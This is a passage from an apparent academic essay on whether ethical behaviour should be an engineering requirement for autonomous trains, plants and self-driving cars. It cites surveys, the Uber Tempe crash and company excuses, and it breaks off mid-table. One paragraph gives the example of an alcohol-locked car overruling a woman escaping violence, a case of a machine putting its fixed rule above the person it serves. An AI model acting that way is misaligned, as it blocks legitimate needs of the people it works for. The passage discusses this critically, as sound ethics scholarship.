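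The claim that designers can't settle everything in advance has to mean that some ethical decisions also stay open. If it only meant that designers can't list every situation, it would be trivial, because an autonomous system is by definition one that acts in situations its designers did not list.

One way to deny this is to restrict where the machine operates. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program. Its designers may not know which move it will make next, but this doesn't matter morally because it can only place stones on a board. A railway can do something similar by fencing its line and sealing its platforms. Where this works, it is probably the best solution. But a city car is useful because it is not confined, and fencing a freight line hundreds of kilometres long would be very expensive.

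Another way is to give the machine a general rule, such as "Stop where the fewest people would die", which applies to every tunnel, including ones the designers have never seen. But somebody still has to decide whether the count includes firefighters, and how to count a passenger who would survive with ruined lungs. Charisi and colleagues note that engineers can implement an abstract guideline only in a reduced form, preferably with one clear interpretation. In a harder case from Nallur, a rescue system may have to choose between a wounded adult with a good chance of recovery and a child with a worse one, and no rule settles that choice if its designer never considered it.

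So designers can fix policies in advance, but they can't foresee every case in which two policies clash or one gives an absurd answer. The argument for equal standing doesn't depend on this limit. Even if the designers of the tunnel train could settle every stopping decision before delivery, these would still be decisions about who runs which risk, and somebody would still have to write them down and check them. If anything, a decision is easier to turn into a requirement when engineers can settle it beforehand.

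The third premise is that safety and security leave some of these decisions undecided. A driving policy that moves risk from car occupants to cyclists can pass an ordinary safety process, and so can a plant that spies on its workers. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who sharply criticize machine ethics, agree that safety is not the whole of ethics, writing that "only the most reductionist account of morality would equate it with preventing harm".

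A manufacturer could answer that most of what safety and security leave undecided, such as the colour of the seats, is nobody else's business. The objection is fair, because an undecided question is not automatically an ethical one. A rough test is whether somebody affected by the decision would have a reasonable complaint. Suppose a pricing system triples the train fare during a flood because demand has gone up. The train is as safe as before and nobody has hacked it, but people trying to leave town have a reasonable complaint, unlike passengers who dislike the colour of their seats. The test is vague, and people will disagree about what is reasonable, but it rules out many trivial cases.

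### The plant that only sounds an alarm

Trentesaux and Karnouskos describe a plant whose control system only triggers an alarm in a fire. The plant could use existing technology for locating people indoors to advise workers on the best way out and to help the firefighters. Trentesaux and Karnouskos ask whether it is ethical for designers not to try their best to save lives, and conclude that engineers must now systematically justify either including ethics or leaving it out.

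The example is meant to show that there is no neutral option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forty workers need a corridor that only thirty can get through before it fills with smoke. A guidance system has to send ten of them the long way round, and somebody has to decide how it picks the ten. Trentesaux and Karnouskos admit that guidance raises this problem, since some people will leave first and others later at greater risk. A plain alarm raises it too, because the thirty who get through will be the fastest, the nearest, or the most familiar with the building, while a visitor or a man with a bad knee is likely to be among the other ten. Designers who choose the alarm are choosing a procedure that predictably works against these people, even though they don't pick them individually.

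Many people would object that failing to help is not as bad as doing harm. They blame somebody who pushes a person into a river much more than a bystander who doesn't jump in to help. There is also no obvious limit to the help a plant could give, and a company can't owe its workers every device that might save a life.

The comparison with a bystander doesn't fit very well, because the company brought the workers into the building and installed the machines that may catch fire. The worry about endless demands is more serious, but safety engineers already limit such demands with the British ALARP rule, which requires the company to fit the guidance system unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

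This answer weakens the case for machine ethics, however. If ALARP already requires the guidance, then the alarm-only plant is mostly an example of poor safety engineering, and a company that did safety properly would provide the guidance without a separate ethical requirement. But ALARP doesn't settle which ten workers should take the longer route, so the ethical question is much more about how the plant guides people than about whether it does.

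Leaving guidance out might also be the right decision. Trentesaux and Karnouskos concede that the system would need to monitor workers in detail, and that a faulty sensor could lead it to give wrong directions. Guidance does better than the alarm in their simulation of a plant fire, but the simulated workers all obey it. A company that weighs these points, consults its workers and chooses the alarm has made a defensible decision. The premise is therefore true in that an omission is a choice for which a company should have reasons, but the omission isn't necessarily wrong.

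### What it costs to add ethics late

Most of the evidence that ethics is expensive to add late concerns other properties. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) organised a series of American workshops on assuring autonomous systems, which means establishing that they can be relied on. In their report, *Assured Autonomy*, they write that a lack of assurance leads to longer development, higher costs, more patching after delivery and trouble with insurance. They also insist that assurance can't be an afterthought. These claims are about assurance in general, and applying them to ethics requires a further inference.

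The strength of that step depends on what the late change affects. If the railway decides after delivery that its trains should stop beyond a tunnel and not inside it, engineers can change the software without altering the trains, although testing it and getting it approved again will cost money. Adding guidance to a plant that has no indoor location sensors means rewiring the building. Removing a surveillance function may be harder still if managers have come to rely on the data to set bonuses, even if the technical work might take an afternoon.

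The best objection is that engineers know least about a system's ethical problems at the start. In *Self-driving Car Acceptance and the Role of Ethics*, Karnouskos (2020) notes that bias in a car's training data may become evident only in specific situations on the road. Trentesaux and Karnouskos build late correction into their own proposal, in which an ethical controller records its decisions in unfamiliar situations so that designers can review them and update the whole fleet. These updates would be pointless if ethics added late were always ineffective.

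A more modest version of the premise holds. Some decisions are easy to make early and hard to change later, such as which sensors a building has, what data they collect and who can see it, and whether the system keeps a record that anybody can examine. Engineers should make these decisions at the design stage, partly because late corrections depend on them. They can often set rules for particular situations later, and will have to for some of them.

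### Whether people will accept the systems

Karnouskos's study is the most direct attempt to test the claim about acceptance. He asked whether the ethical framework behind a self-driving car's decisions affects people's acceptance of such cars, considering only unavoidable fatal accidents. His questionnaire had four statements for each of five frameworks and four more about acceptance, and 126 respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. He initially targeted master's students, and 59 per cent of the respondents were under thirty.

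The frameworks were deontology, utilitarianism (the form of consequentialism that maximises total benefit), relativism, absolutism and pluralism. Relativists hold that right and wrong depend on the society, while absolutists hold that the same rules apply everywhere. Pluralists accept some shared values but let cultures apply them differently.

Karnouskos then used structural equation modelling, a statistical method that treats each framework as a hidden attitude behind the answers to its four statements. It estimates how strongly each attitude goes with acceptance, expressed as a path coefficient. A coefficient of 0.350 means that people who score one standard deviation higher on that attitude score 0.350 standard deviations higher on acceptance, if the other four attitudes stay the same.

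| Framework | Path coefficient | One of its four statements, shortened | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.350 | The car should always minimise loss of life | 76% |
| Deontology | 0.265 | The car should not kill innocent pedestrians | 74% |
| Relativism | 0.244 | There is no universal right or wrong, so the car should follow its society's morals | 52% |
| Absolutism | 0.218 | There are global moral rules that all cars should follow | 69% |
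| Pluralism | 0.362 | The car should respect human rights, then do what is best for society | 69% |

All five coefficients are positive and statistically significant. Karnouskos concludes that all five frameworks affect acceptance and that the data give no reason to prefer one of them. He argues that manufacturers and legislators should take the matter seriously because it could decide whether the cars succeed on the market. He also cautions that support from the data is not proof.

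All five coefficients are positive, which is odd because some of these frameworks contradict each other. If 69 per cent of the respondents believe in global moral rules and 52 per cent believe that there is no universal right or wrong, at least 21 per cent must have agreed with both. Perhaps they read the statements loosely. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. They would score high on every framework and on acceptance, which would produce positive coefficients even if ethics had no influence.

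The measure of acceptance is also flawed. Three of its four statements are about wanting, trusting or buying self-driving cars, but the fourth, with which 56 per cent agreed, is "Ethics should be integrated in self-driving cars". People who care about ethics will naturally agree with it, so part of the link between ethics and acceptance is built into the measure. Most importantly, no respondent compared a car that follows social norms with one that breaks them. The survey shows that people who have moral expectations of self-driving cars also tend to like the idea of such cars, but it doesn't show that they would reject a car that failed to meet those expectations, and it doesn't cover trains or factories.

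There is some reason to think that what people accept can differ from what is ethical. In online studies by Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, people approved of cars that they would not choose for themselves. People also put up with much that they perhaps shouldn't. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish acceptance from acceptability, citing smartphone tracking software, which the public may well accept although it invades their privacy.

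They also ask whom or what the public is supposed to trust. If it is the algorithm, the company has to open it to scrutiny. If it is the designers, they need a code of conduct, and if it is the development process, it needs standards and certificates, like those for fair-trade goods. None of these measures requires the machine to have morals, but they suggest that a company worried about acceptance would be wise to specify what its system will do and let others check it.

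The claim about acceptance is therefore the weakest of the six. It gives a company a commercial motive, which will be strong for a car brand but fairly weak for a supplier of factory software that the public has never heard of. The argument does not need this claim, because the workers in the factory have the same complaint however weak the supplier's motive is.

### Should the machine itself reason about ethics?

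None of the six premises requires a machine that thinks about right and wrong, but much of the published opposition to machine ethics is opposition to such machines. The philosopher Paul Formosa and the computer scientist Malcolm Ryan define an artificial moral agent as a machine that takes in information from its surroundings, makes ethical judgements and acts on them in complex and novel situations, without human input at the time. In *Making Moral Machines*, they defend the responsible development of such agents against van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who want a moratorium on selling them.

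Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject every reason that machine ethicists have given for building moral agents. One reason is that machines can hurt people, but so can lawnmowers and lifts, and engineers have always dealt with this by adding guards and sensors or by limiting where people use the machine. They say that makers who want a safe robot should call it safe. Calling it moral encourages people to believe, falsely, that it cares about them, which may help sales.

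Some machine ethicists hope that a moral machine would refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins respond with the example of a car that won't start if it detects alcohol on the driver's breath. A woman who has had a few drinks at home tries to escape from a violent partner and can't start the car. It's not clear that this powerful example helps their case, because the car does no moral reasoning. It has a fixed safety device of the kind they recommend, and the device fails because it can't take the violence into account. A car that could weigh the circumstances might let her drive away, as might one with a simple emergency override. The example does show that a machine with the power to overrule people can do serious damage when it is wrong.

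Others hope that machines will be better moral reasoners than people, since machines don't get tired or play favourites. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that we could only know this if we had a standard of moral truth to judge them by, and that philosophers have serious objections to every account of how we could know such truths. Like the philosopher Shannon Vallor, they also worry that we could lose our own moral skill by handing our decisions to machines, even if the machines were better at making them.

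Miles Brundage argued in *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014) that machine ethics may make good behaviour more likely in some situations but can't guarantee it, because ethics itself is unsettled, computers have limited power, and the world is too complicated to predict. He added that even a technical solution would not be enough to ensure that intelligent systems are good for society. All of this seems right, but safety engineers don't offer guarantees either. They reduce risk until it is tolerable, and an ethical requirement could reasonably aim for something similar. Brundage's argument counts against the view that an ethical component makes supervision, law and careful design unnecessary.

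In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2019), Cave and colleagues found good initial reasons for research on machine ethics but listed four risks. An ethical machine might fail, or somebody might turn it into an unethical one. Machines built around one set of values might crowd out other values. Engineers might create machines that can themselves be wronged. People who leave moral decisions to machines might become worse at making them.

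These four risks matter to different degrees for a train or a plant. There is no reason to think that a train controller can be wronged, whatever may be true of future machines. The crowding out of other values is a real concern if three or four suppliers equip most of the world's factories. Failure or corruption is the most practical risk, and attackers make it worse. Nallur remarks that a small change in one laboratory robot's code, even a typing error that the computer accepts as valid, could completely reverse the robot's priorities. A train with a fixed stopping rule can also contain errors, but there are fewer places where they could go unnoticed.

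Formosa and Ryan answer the critics partly by requiring less of a moral agent. Their example is a car that, when a crash is inevitable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves into the lane with fewer to maximise total happiness. The car qualifies as a moral agent because it represents an ethical principle explicitly and applies it to situations that its makers did not list. They call its judgement simplistic and leave open whether anyone should build it, but they think engineers could probably build a very simple version already. They answer the charge that nobody can put ethics into computational form by pointing out that computers learned to play expert Go even though nobody could write down how to do it. The comparison is a little generous, because Go has a clear measure of success that ethics may lack. They would like to replace blanket arguments about moral machines with questions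 about which kind of agent suits which context and purpose.

If the lane-counting car is a moral agent, then moral agency is much more ordinary than the critics suggest. A safety engineer would probably describe the same software as a casualty-minimising function, without mentioning happiness. She would question whether the sensors can count pedestrians reliably at that speed. The car only does the counting, and it was the software's developers who decided that numbers are what matter.

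Part of the disagreement is therefore about words. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reserve the term "artificial moral agent" for machines that do their own moral reasoning beyond questions of safety and security. In a joint reply to them, the machine ethicists Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019) also apply it to machines that are only implicitly ethical. A tunnel train with a fixed, well-chosen stopping place is a moral agent only by the broader definition. The proposed moratorium covers robots that "claim" ethical reasoning skills, so it wouldn't apply to this train, and a company could avoid it by removing the claim from its marketing.

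The critics are right that the general case for moral reasoning in machines is weak, but that alone doesn't justify a moratorium. The moratorium has to rest on the harms that van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe, mainly deception and the loss of human skill and control. Those harms depend heavily on the product. A talking care robot that seems to have a conscience could easily mislead a lonely person, whereas a brake controller could hardly mislead anyone that way. Explicit ethical reasoning may be worthwhile where situations vary so much that every fixed rule gives bad answers. Whether that is true of a given train or plant is a design question, and engineers can specify ethical behaviour before answering it.

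### People disagree about ethics

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also mention the philosopher Ryan Tonkens's argument that building moral machines is pointless because people will never agree on which ethical theory to program. This objection threatens the whole argument for equal standing, because a requirement has to state something definite even if the machine does no reasoning. Nallur surveyed the existing implementations and found no consensus on which theory suits any particular domain.

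The largest body of evidence on this disagreement comes from the Moral Machine experiment, which Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and clicked on the one of two outcomes they preferred. For example, the car might stay in its lane and kill an elderly man, or swerve and kill a boy. Each session had thirteen such scenarios. The researchers varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were humans or pets, and whether they were crossing legally. Because the combinations changed between scenarios, the researchers could estimate how much each factor mattered by itself. They collected about forty million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

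People across the world strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Other preferences varied between countries, which fell into three broad groups that the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern group, which included Japan and Taiwan. Participants from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving towards pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those from countries with greater economic inequality distinguished more between victims of high and low status.

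The results are less helpful to a car designer than they look. The participants were internet volunteers, many of them young men. They also had to pick a victim, because the website gave them no way to say that the car should ignore age and status. Karnouskos's survey did offer a statement to that effect, and 69 per cent agreed that the car should treat all humans as equal. He also notes that a German ethics commission has opposed decisions based on personal features such as age, so an official body has rejected one of the three strongest preferences in the experiment. Engineers can learn from surveys what people expect, but somebody still has to decide whether those expectations are good.

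Formosa and Ryan point out that, despite this disagreement, people agree on many ethical questions, e.g. that it is wrong to kill for fun, and that fields such as medicine and war have principles with broad if not universal support. Nallur suggests working out an ethics for each domain before attempting a general one. This seems promising for industrial systems, where the questions are usually narrow. People who disagree about whether a car should favour children may well agree that a train should not stop in a tunnel full of smoke, or that a plant should not sell its workers' medical data.

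People also disagree widely about how much safety risk to tolerate, but brakes still need a specification. Committees and regulators pick a figure, publish it, and revise it when enough people object. The comparison with ethics is imperfect, because safety disputes are often about how much of an agreed quantity to allow, while ethical disputes may be about whether something matters at all. A committee can choose a figure between two proposed accident rates, but it has no such midpoint to choose when a worker thinks secret monitoring wrongs her and a manager sees nothing wrong with it.

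Differences in ethical rules between places also cause practical problems. Karnouskos asks what should happen when two cars with different ethical frameworks need to cooperate, and whether the outcome they negotiate might violate the ethics of one of them. A simpler version of this problem arises when a train crosses a border. Ethical requirements are still possible, but the specification should record who chose the rule and for which country and use, so that people who disagree know what they are disagreeing with.

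### What kind of standing follows

The premises don't support giving ethical concerns the same weight as safety, because none of them compares the importance of the two. The example of the alarm-only plant is persuasive because lives are at stake. Anyone who wanted privacy to count as much as physical safety would have to argue for that separately, and the right weighting would probably differ between a small loss of privacy that prevents many deaths and a total loss that prevents a few bruises.

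The premises also do not show that ethics deserves as much money and expertise as safety. They support devoting some of both, early in the design, to sensors, data and records that would be expensive to change later. Beyond that, the sensible amount depends on the product. A system that allocates ambulances may need much more of an ethicist's time than a sealed airport shuttle, which may need a few days.

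The argument for equal legal force needs a further premise, that companies will not do enough unless the law compels them. If the public rejected systems that break social norms, market pressure would partly replace legal compulsion and the law would be less necessary, so the claim about acceptance weakens the case for legislation. Topcu and colleagues also warn that too strong a legal requirement for assurance may stifle innovation, while one that is too weak puts the public at risk now.

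The premises do support giving ethics an equal place in the design process, at least for systems that take over a choice from people. If such a system makes decisions that someone could reasonably complain about, if safety and security don't settle those decisions, and if leaving them unspecified settles them by default, then engineers should write down what the system is to do and test whether it does it. They should also be able to stop the release when it doesn't, because a property isn't a requirement in the engineering sense if the product can ship without it. This holds whether the designers use a fixed rule or an explicit ethical controller, and they can still put safety first when it conflicts with ethics.

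## Why companies leave ethics out, and the replies

If ethical behaviour has an equal place in the design process, a company will sometimes have to delay a product because of it. Companies have several reasons to avoid this, some of them good. Trentesaux and Karnouskos's 2020 chapter identified five forms of reluctance towards ethics among researchers and engineers, and Trentesaux and Caillaud name two of them. The first is the belief that safety studies are enough, which is false for machines that spy on people or shift risk between them. The second is the belief that ethics is not the engineer's problem. The other positions below come from the wider debate about autonomous machines, not from that list.

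Trentesaux and Caillaud also suggest that researchers hold back from ethics because they lack hindsight, want to stay with what they trust, avoid risk, and prefer problems that are easier to handle technically. An engineer asked to make a robot considerate doesn't know how to begin or how to tell when she has finished, whereas she would know both if asked to shorten its stopping distance. So a company can end up with no ethical requirement even though nobody there objected to one.

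### What companies say in public

The best evidence on what companies say about ethics concerns self-driving cars. In *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021) asked the 66 companies that held a Californian permit to test such cars in June 2020 for their business and technical reports from the previous five years. They also searched the companies' websites, and collected 86 documents from 29 companies in total. They read these for statements on 21 ethical issues, taken from a compilation of AI ethics guidelines, and checked their reading with a keyword-counting program.

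Martinho and colleagues found a wide range of ethical issues in the documents, with safety and cybersecurity at the top, and concluded that the companies seem to be aware of the ethics of their technology and engaged with it. This counts against the idea that the industry ignores the subject. It is weaker evidence about what the companies do, because a company can discuss privacy at length in an annual report without ever having held back a car over it. Companies also write these reports for investors, customers and regulators, and Martinho and colleagues describe the tone as overwhelmingly positive. The other 37 permit holders contributed no documents.

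The documents also suggested that the companies shared a strategy of choosing the design with the lowest risk of liability. The companies relied on existing rules and regulations, quick investigation of accidents, and collision-avoidance software. This is a sensible way to avoid lawsuits, and much of it also protects people. But it gives a company little reason to address a wrong that nobody is likely to sue over.

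There is much less evidence about factories. In *Safety and Ethics of Autonomous Systems*, the industry analyst de Leeuw described a half-day meeting in London on that subject, where Yokogawa was the only major supplier of industrial automation. Attendance at one meeting is weak evidence, since the other suppliers may have been absent for unrelated reasons. Leitão and Karnouskos offer a more charitable explanation for the lack of interest, which is that people in industry are usually pessimistic and conservative about autonomous systems and would rather control a machine strictly than let it decide. A plant that leaves no decisions to its machines needs less machine ethics than a robotaxi company.

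### "Ethics is not the engineer's job"

The philosopher Richard De George gave a careful version of this position in a classic article on the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars*, summarise his view and argue against it. De George held that engineers must meet the safety standards of their time and that customers are entitled to know how safe a car is. But he thought engineers should not, in general, have to challenge their managers' decisions, especially since doing so could end their careers. In his view, regulators should have the main responsibility for correcting safety problems.

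This view has a lot of merit. Nobody elected the engineer, and she has no special authority to decide how much risk a cyclist should bear for the sake of a passenger. On a large project she may control only one small component. Borenstein and colleagues themselves distinguish designers, who have a say in higher-level decisions, from coders, who mostly implement what the designers specify. It would be unfair to expect a junior coder to risk her job over a policy her managers chose.

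However, an engineer can leave an ethical decision to others only if somebody has noticed that it needs to be made, and often only the engineer could notice. In *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), a published discussion among three engineers and computer scientists and a lawyer, Philip Koopman describes testing a widely used computer vision system. With a little random noise in the picture, the system failed to detect people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests through long stretches of video, although any human viewer could see them. He has a similar worry about wheelchair users, because they seldom appear in randomly collected training data. A manager can decide how much to spend on fixing such a problem, and a regulator can forbid the sale of the car, but neither will know about the problem unless an engineer looks for it and reports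 it.

The professional bodies mostly take this middle view. In the US, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered the case of "Engineer A", who works on the risk management team for a driverless vehicle. It decided that he must clearly express any concerns about the vehicle's safety, look for technical ways to reduce the risk, and if necessary propose further study before the company uses the system, but he doesn't have to get the company to agree. In Britain, *National Engineering Policy Centre identifies challenges for the development of autonomous systems*, from the Royal Academy of Engineering, lists professional responsibility among the matters that need action.

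Most engineering codes tell engineers to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first, but Borenstein and colleagues point out that this duty is hard to apply when professionals disagree or there is little precedent. They prefer a set of rules that one of them, Keith Miller, helped to write. Under the first rule, everyone who designs, develops or deploys a computing system shares moral responsibility for it and for its foreseeable effects, so neither an engineer nor her manager can pass all of the responsibility to the other. People can still dispute which effects are foreseeable, particularly with an autonomous machine.

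Raising safety concerns can also put an employee's job at risk. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, sued the company in a federal court in California. He alleges that Figure dismissed him that September, days after his most direct safety complaints. He also alleges that he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that the company had gutted a safety plan after presenting it to investors. Figure answered that it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations falsehoods that it would discredit in court. The complaint gives only one side of the dispute, so it is not, on its own, evidence of how Figure treats safety.

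Formal requirements make it easier for engineers to object. Without them, an engineer who thinks a robot hits too hard has to tell her boss that his judgement is bad. If the specification contains a maximum force and a test for it, she only has to report that the robot failed the test. The company can still ignore her, but it then has to overrule a specification it approved.

### "A person is still in charge"

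Many companies would say that their machine doesn't need ethics because a human supervises it. Sometimes this is a complete answer. If a robot stops and waits whenever it is unsure, and a trained operator has ten minutes to decide what it should do, the operator is making the decision.

Relying on a human operator is a poor answer when the operator has only two seconds to act. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so if a supervisor needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, the car will travel about 42 metres before it begins to slow down. Borenstein and colleagues want designers to consider the average time between interventions and the average time a person takes to intervene. The first affects the second, because as the machine improves, its supervisor goes longer without having to do anything and is less likely to be paying attention when it fails.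 People also tend to trust machines too much. Borenstein and colleagues cite a study of a simulated emergency in which participants may have placed too much trust in a robot even when it seemed to be malfunctioning.

When such an arrangement fails, the supervisor often takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame for an accident despite having had little control over the system, which protects the technology and its maker.

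In March 2018 an Uber test car, driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and that it did not account for people crossing outside marked crossings. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They charged Vasquez in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

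Vasquez is only a partial example of a moral crumple zone. Watching the road was her job, and the investigators named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. They also listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. The outcome is uncomfortable because only she was prosecuted, even though the company could foresee that people who watch a mostly reliable machine for hours will stop watching.

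In the roundtable, Koopman proposes that a vehicle is not autonomous if anyone inside it, or monitoring it from elsewhere, can take the blame for a mistake that leads to a crash. Under this definition, a company could not call its car driverless and then blame the supervisor for a crash.

Companies disagree about what the human supervisor is for. Martinho and colleagues found that they differed in how much authority they gave remote operators. When Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat of each car to monitor it, although it is hard to drive from that seat. If a company relies on such a person as its ethical safeguard, the specification should state what the person can see, how long they have to react and what they can override. Test engineers could then measure whether ordinary people can do the job, including when they are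 tired at the end of a shift.

A human in charge can also create an ethical problem. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home. If NEO can't do a chore by itself, a 1X employee can operate it remotely and see through its cameras. This probably makes the robot less likely to make a mistake, but it also lets a stranger see inside someone's home. 1X requires the owner's approval for these sessions and lets owners put rooms off limits, but the owner's children and visitors may not have agreed to them.

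### "It is only a prototype"

*This Is Just a Prototype*, a 2020 study by Vakkuri and colleagues of how ethics gets ignored in software teams that work like startups, takes its title from this excuse. The excuse is reasonable for a robot arm on a laboratory bench. Most prototypes never reach a customer, and writing a detailed fairness policy for a machine that will soon be scrapped is a waste of an engineer's time.

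The excuse that a machine is only a prototype works less well for cyber-physical systems than for ordinary software, because a prototype vehicle can run somebody over. The car that killed Herzberg was a prototype. The ethical requirements should depend on who is exposed to the machine, whatever the company calls it. A company could reasonably exempt a prototype from most of them while only its own informed staff are near it, and end the exemption when the machine leaves the fenced test area.

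A more ambitious version of the excuse is that a machine already for sale or in service isn't good enough yet but should improve with experience. William Widen, the lawyer in the Koopman and colleagues roundtable, discusses the stock market filing of Aurora, an American developer of self-driving vehicles. He reads it as leaving open whether Aurora would remove the safety driver only when it was highly confident that the machine was safer than a human, or earlier, in the hope that the machine would become safer later. He thinks the second policy looks a lot like using other road users as guinea pigs.

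There is a reasonable argument that releasing self-driving cars early could save lives. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet causes twenty more deaths than human drivers would in its first year, learns from its mistakes, and then prevents a hundred deaths in every later year. If the company could only learn on public roads, each year of delay would avoid or postpone twenty deaths but allow a hundred that the fleet could have prevented. However, the company is much surer of the twenty deaths than of the hundred it would prevent, and the twenty people and their families did not agree to take part. Koopman thought from early on that self-driving cars would need to be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers. One reason was that the public sees the people a machine kills but not the people it saves. The other was that a company will be unsure how safe its cars are when it first releases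 them, so it needs a margin for error. He also notes that driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking, keeps making human drivers safer, which raises the standard that self-driving cars must meet.

### "The law will tell us what to do"

A company that waits for legislation before building ethics into its systems has a good argument. Legislators have a better claim than engineers to speak for the public, and their rules also bind competitors, so a careful company doesn't lose business to a careless one.

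The Pinto met the rear-end collision standards of its time, but people still died. Borenstein and colleagues use the case to argue that standards are necessary but often insufficient, particularly when technology changes faster than the rules. They add that manufacturers have chosen very different designs, some that keep a human driver involved and some that don't. Regulators therefore have trouble writing one rule that fits them all.

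Companies also influence the rules they say they are waiting for. At the London meeting that de Leeuw attended, one participant complained that standards are written by those who can afford to attend the committee meetings, so large industrial firms dominate and startups go unheard. He saw public regulation as a way to restore the balance. Koopman says that many developers of self-driving vehicles won't make a substantive commitment to safety standards that their own industry helped to write. A company that refuses voluntary standards can't credibly blame its inaction on the lack of mandatory ones.

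A company that waits for a regulator's instructions on ethics may be told only to consider the matter. In September 2016, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018), the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked developers to certify that they had considered ethics when they assessed the safety of their vehicles.

Even when a law is so clear that no one needs an ethicist to interpret it, engineers have to turn it into a requirement and test the vehicles against it thoroughly. American drivers, for example, have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had to recall its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

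The law can also encourage bad design. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, counts the incentives that legal systems create among the ethical challenges of ordinary driving. For example, if courts nearly always blame the driver behind for a rear-end collision, a manufacturer could reduce its liability by making its cars brake hard even for a plastic bag. More people might suffer whiplash, but the manufacturer would rarely have to pay for it.

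### "It costs money and no customer asks for it"

Companies are more candid in this objection than in the others, and they are often right. Buyers of factory robots ask about price, speed and reliability. A supplier that spends a tenth of its budget on ethics, which no buyer mentions, may lose the contract to one that doesn't.

Part of the reply is that the customer is often the wrong person to ask. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), a study of six industry cases, starts from the observation that autonomous systems sometimes blur the idea of an active user. A pedestrian doesn't use the robotaxi that brakes for her, and a warehouse worker didn't choose the robot that sets his pace. Neither has an opportunity to ask for anything, so a lack of customer requests is very weak evidence of what they would want.

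Even where the harm is physical, the cheapest decision for the company can be the wrong one. Koopman distinguishes risk management, which reduces a company's financial losses, from safety. The two conflict when a better design costs more than the company expects to pay in settlements for the few people who will be killed or badly injured without it. To use invented figures, suppose a guard costs £40 per robot and the company sells 500,000 robots, for a total of £20 million. If the guards would prevent eight deaths, and the company expects to settle each death for £2 million, it saves £4 million by leaving them off. The Ford Pinto became notorious because of this kind of reasoning.

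Koopman adds that companies often underestimate how frequently something bad will happen, and don't fully count the damage to their reputation. If sixteen people die instead of eight, the settlements come to £32 million and the guards would have been the better investment. So a more careful calculation will often favour safety.

Commercial interest will favour ethics less often than safety. A family can sue over a death, but a worker whom the company monitors in secret will not sue, so the expected cost of wronging him is close to zero. Avoiding wrongs of this kind may not pay for itself, although advocates of machine ethics sometimes promise that good behaviour does. The better reply is that safety didn't always pay for itself either, and commercial interest was never the only reason to require it. Koopman recommends the arrangement in aviation, where all companies must meet the same level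 of safety and compete on other things.

Companies that make the cost argument also treat ethics as one large purchase, and their managers may reject it as too expensive without having seen a price for any particular requirement. A new stopping rule for a train will usually cost far less than rewiring a plant. Protecting workers' privacy can even save money, if the company does it by fitting fewer sensors.

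### "The trolley problem never happens"

When engineers hear the word "ethics", many of them think of the runaway trolley, an example that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. Most people think it is right to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but that a surgeon must not kill one patient and use his organs to save five others. Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the name "trolley problem" to the puzzle of explaining this difference. Strictly speaking, a single dilemma about a trolley is a trolley case, and the trolley problem is about comparing such cases.

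Himmelreich describes a trolley case for self-driving cars. A car is approaching a tunnel when a person suddenly appears in front of it. It can either run her over or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. He says a trolley case requires that a collision be imminent and unavoidable, that the driver or machine can still choose who gets hurt, and that the outcome of each choice is certain.

Martinho and colleagues reviewed 238 scientific publications on the ethics of self-driving vehicles and found the trolley problem in more than half. They found no such dilemmas in companies' documents, only hints of concern about extreme traffic situations. Koopman complains that the trolley problem has distracted attention from more pressing questions, such as who should decide when a vehicle is ready for the road.

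The engineers' usual reply is that the car should just brake. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist in the same roundtable, gives a better version of this reply. A learner driver who turns into a narrow street knows to slow down in case something suddenly blocks the way. Good drivers recognise these earlier decisions, so they rarely have to choose between two victims. Kuipers also argues that a real car never has certain information about what is in front of it or what its actions will cause. It has to weigh many possible situations by their probability, and very few of them have only two outcomes, both fatal.

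A simple calculation supports him. A car that travels at speed *v*, takes a time *t* to react and then slows down at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

to stop. Suppose a child runs out 12 metres ahead, the car takes half a second to react, and it then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Speed when the child appears | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Speed on reaching the child |
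|---|---|---|---|---|
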